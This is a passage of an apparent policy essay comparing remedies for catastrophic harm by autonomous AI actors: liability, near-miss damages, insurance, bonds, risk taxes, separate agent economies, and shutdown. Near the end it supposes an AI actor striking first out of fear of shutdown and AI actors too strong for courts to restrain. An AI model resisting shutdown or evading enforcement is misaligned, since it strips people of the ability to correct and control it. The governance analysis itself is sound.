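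Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the near miss is linked to the risk of catastrophe. Developers would then pay most for failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible, but courts would have to measure a connection that safety researchers can't yet measure well.

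Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

### Insurance and bonds

The law could require the AI actor to buy insurance for the full 1,000 before it runs the plant. An insurer that could inspect the plant would charge about 20 a year without the valve and almost nothing with it, so the AI actor would buy the valve. If the insurer couldn't inspect the plant, it would have to charge the same either way, and the AI actor would save 5 by leaving the valve out.

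Insurance can even make an accident more likely. An AI actor worth 400 would have bought the valve to protect its own assets, since 2% of 400 is 8, but full insurance removes that reason to buy it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell again found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

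Insurers know very little about what AI systems do. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they can't tell which models their customers run, or for what purpose. By April 2026, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies covered at most $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI's total cover was reportedly about $300 million. Zucca's worry about many AI entities sharing one flawed model also applies to insurance.

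Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to develop like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but the prospects are worse for catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against such events and calls truly existential risks commercially uninsurable.

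Trout would therefore make insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks. The best insurer would be a specialised one owned jointly by a few major developers, because each would lose money if another was careless. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement through its own subsidiary. Trout hopes that precautions against large disasters would also reduce the risk of the very largest. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes a talk by Weil, adds that the required cover should grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

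Insurance doesn't replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. If victims can't sue the AI actor, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to care about the valve.

A bond avoids the need for an insurer. The AI actor would deposit money before it started the plant and lose the deposit if it caused an accident. A bond of just over 250 would make the valve worth buying, since 2% of 250 is 5. The bond needn't cover the full harm of 1,000 to prevent the accident, but the victims would recover only about a quarter of their losses if one happened anyway.

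The main drawback of bonds is that they shut out owners who could pay for the risk but can't raise the deposit. Shavell makes this point about minimum asset requirements, using the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Requiring every owner to have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay the $100,000. When the possible harm is irreversible, excluding them seems justified.

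Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land after surface mining. Some states accepted a large company's own promise instead of a deposit, and by 2016 three of the biggest coal companies had filed for bankruptcy. An AI actor's bond would be equally unreliable if the actor kept the money itself.

### Taxing the risk

A tax on the risk would apply before any accident, so no one would have to collect 1,000 from an owner worth 10. The AI actor would pay 20 a year if it ran the plant without the valve and nothing if it installed one, so it would spend 5 on the valve.

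In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the tax on automation equals the damage a firm does to others. In the earlier example with ten firms, automating a job saved a firm 30 and cut total sales by 40, of which the firm lost 4. The tax would be the other 36. Automating the job would then leave the firm 10 worse off, so it would keep the worker. If automation saved 50 instead, the firm would gain 10 after tax and go ahead, which is right because the saving exceeds the total lost sales. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. As displaced workers found better-paid jobs, both the damage and the tax would shrink.

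That tax falls on companies that replace workers, and its size depends on wages and spending, which governments already measure. A tax on catastrophic risk is much harder to set because officials would have to estimate the chance of an accident. If they thought it was 0.2% instead of 2%, they would charge 2 a year, and the AI actor would pay the tax and go without the valve.

*The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes a scheme that doesn't require such precise knowledge. Each party would pay or receive money according to how its behaviour compared with the average, at a price that depended on the measured result. Suppose three plants discharge 2, 4 and 6 tons, and the river's condition at the end of the year sets the price at 10 a ton. The average is 4 tons, so the dirtiest plant pays 20 and the cleanest receives 20. The payments always balance, and no official has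 to estimate the damage beforehand. One of the paper's applications is an AI arms race in which firms invest too much. The scheme could work for a river that recovers each year, but in an irreversible catastrophe the price would be set too late.

### Separating the two economies

Another approach is to insulate people from AI agents' dealings. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with each other. The paper calls this economy permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. Giving the agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money, for example, could make it less permeable.

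In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading apparently helped to cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. A five-second pause in trading one important contract helped to end the fall. Exchanges between the AI economy and the human one could have similar pauses, which would give people time to react before a panic spread.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that people would get nothing out of a completely sealed economy. They also point out that no single actor controls how permeable its boundary is. A company that opened a new channel to the agents' markets would keep the profits, while everyone shared the risk.

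A separate currency would not protect the town, because a plant paid in AI money would still discharge its waste into the same river and use the same land and electricity. Protecting people from physical harm would require physical distance, but some harms, such as damage to the atmosphere, would reach people from anywhere on Earth. On Salib and Goldstein's account, separation could also make AI actors more dangerous, because AI actors that trade less with people have less to lose by fighting them.

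### Stopping the harm first

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano remarked that if people controlled 99% of resources, they could do better than copy the AI's strategy, because they could coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI systems. A majority that can do this can stop a harm at its source, so it doesn't have to put a price on the damage or hope that the AI responsible can pay for it.

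The majority has to notice the danger and act before the harm occurs. It also has to agree on who will bear the cost, which brings back the free-rider problem, especially between governments.

Prevention can also provoke a first strike from an AI actor that fears being shut down. People could reduce that fear by announcing rules against specific dangers in advance, such as running a plant without a safety valve, and acting only when a rule is broken. The AI actor could then stay safe by obeying the rules, but narrower rules would cover fewer dangers.

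Christiano's remark also relies on people being the majority. If their share of resources fell to 1%, AI actors would decide which harms to stop and would have little reason to stop those that hurt only people.

### What the enforcer must be able to do

These remedies don't work on an AI actor that can ignore them. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a man who owns a cabbage patch will lose his cabbages to a bigger neighbour unless the state intervenes.

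In Shavell's model, an AI actor too strong to be made to pay behaves like one too poor to pay, because what matters is how much a court can take. A weak enforcer can achieve more with small demands before an accident than with a huge one afterwards. Suppose an AI actor owns 10,000, but the worst that people can do when it disobeys an order is to cut off its power for a month, which costs it 30. If an accident happens and a court orders it to pay 1,000, it will refuse and lose 30. With a 2% chance of an accident, its expected loss is only 0.6, so it won't buy the valve for 5. Yet it would pay a tax of 20 or obey an order to install the valve, since refusing either would cost it 30.

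| Remedy | What the enforcer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Take 1,000 from the AI actor | After the catastrophe |
| Damages for near misses | Make the developer pay | After a smaller harm |
| Tax on the risk | Collect 20 | Every year |
| Bond | Hold on to a deposit of just over 250 | Before the plant starts |
| Compulsory insurance | Keep uninsured owners from operating | Before the plant starts |
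| Separate economies | Control the points of exchange | All the time |
| Ban or shutdown | Find the activity and stop it, by force if necessary | Before the harm |

Weil's proposal requires fairly little because it targets developers, which are companies with human managers and bank accounts. But a developer can respond only while it controls the system. Once an AI actor is independent, fining the company that made it may discourage the next release without restraining the AI actor.

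Insurance and bond requirements can be even easier to enforce, because people can withhold something from anyone who doesn't meet them. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most of the world's tankers if they carried Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the ships had almost nowhere to unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. The ports only had to turn the ships away. Chip makers and power companies could likewise refuse to supply any AI actor without insurance or a bond.

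A single supplier that kept selling to an AI actor could defeat such a boycott, and the boycott would fail completely against an AI actor with its own chip factories and power stations. People might therefore have to prohibit AI actors from owning such facilities. That rule would be easiest to enforce early, while AI actors still had to buy from human suppliers. However, it would take away some of the property rights that were supposed to make AI actors willing to bargain.
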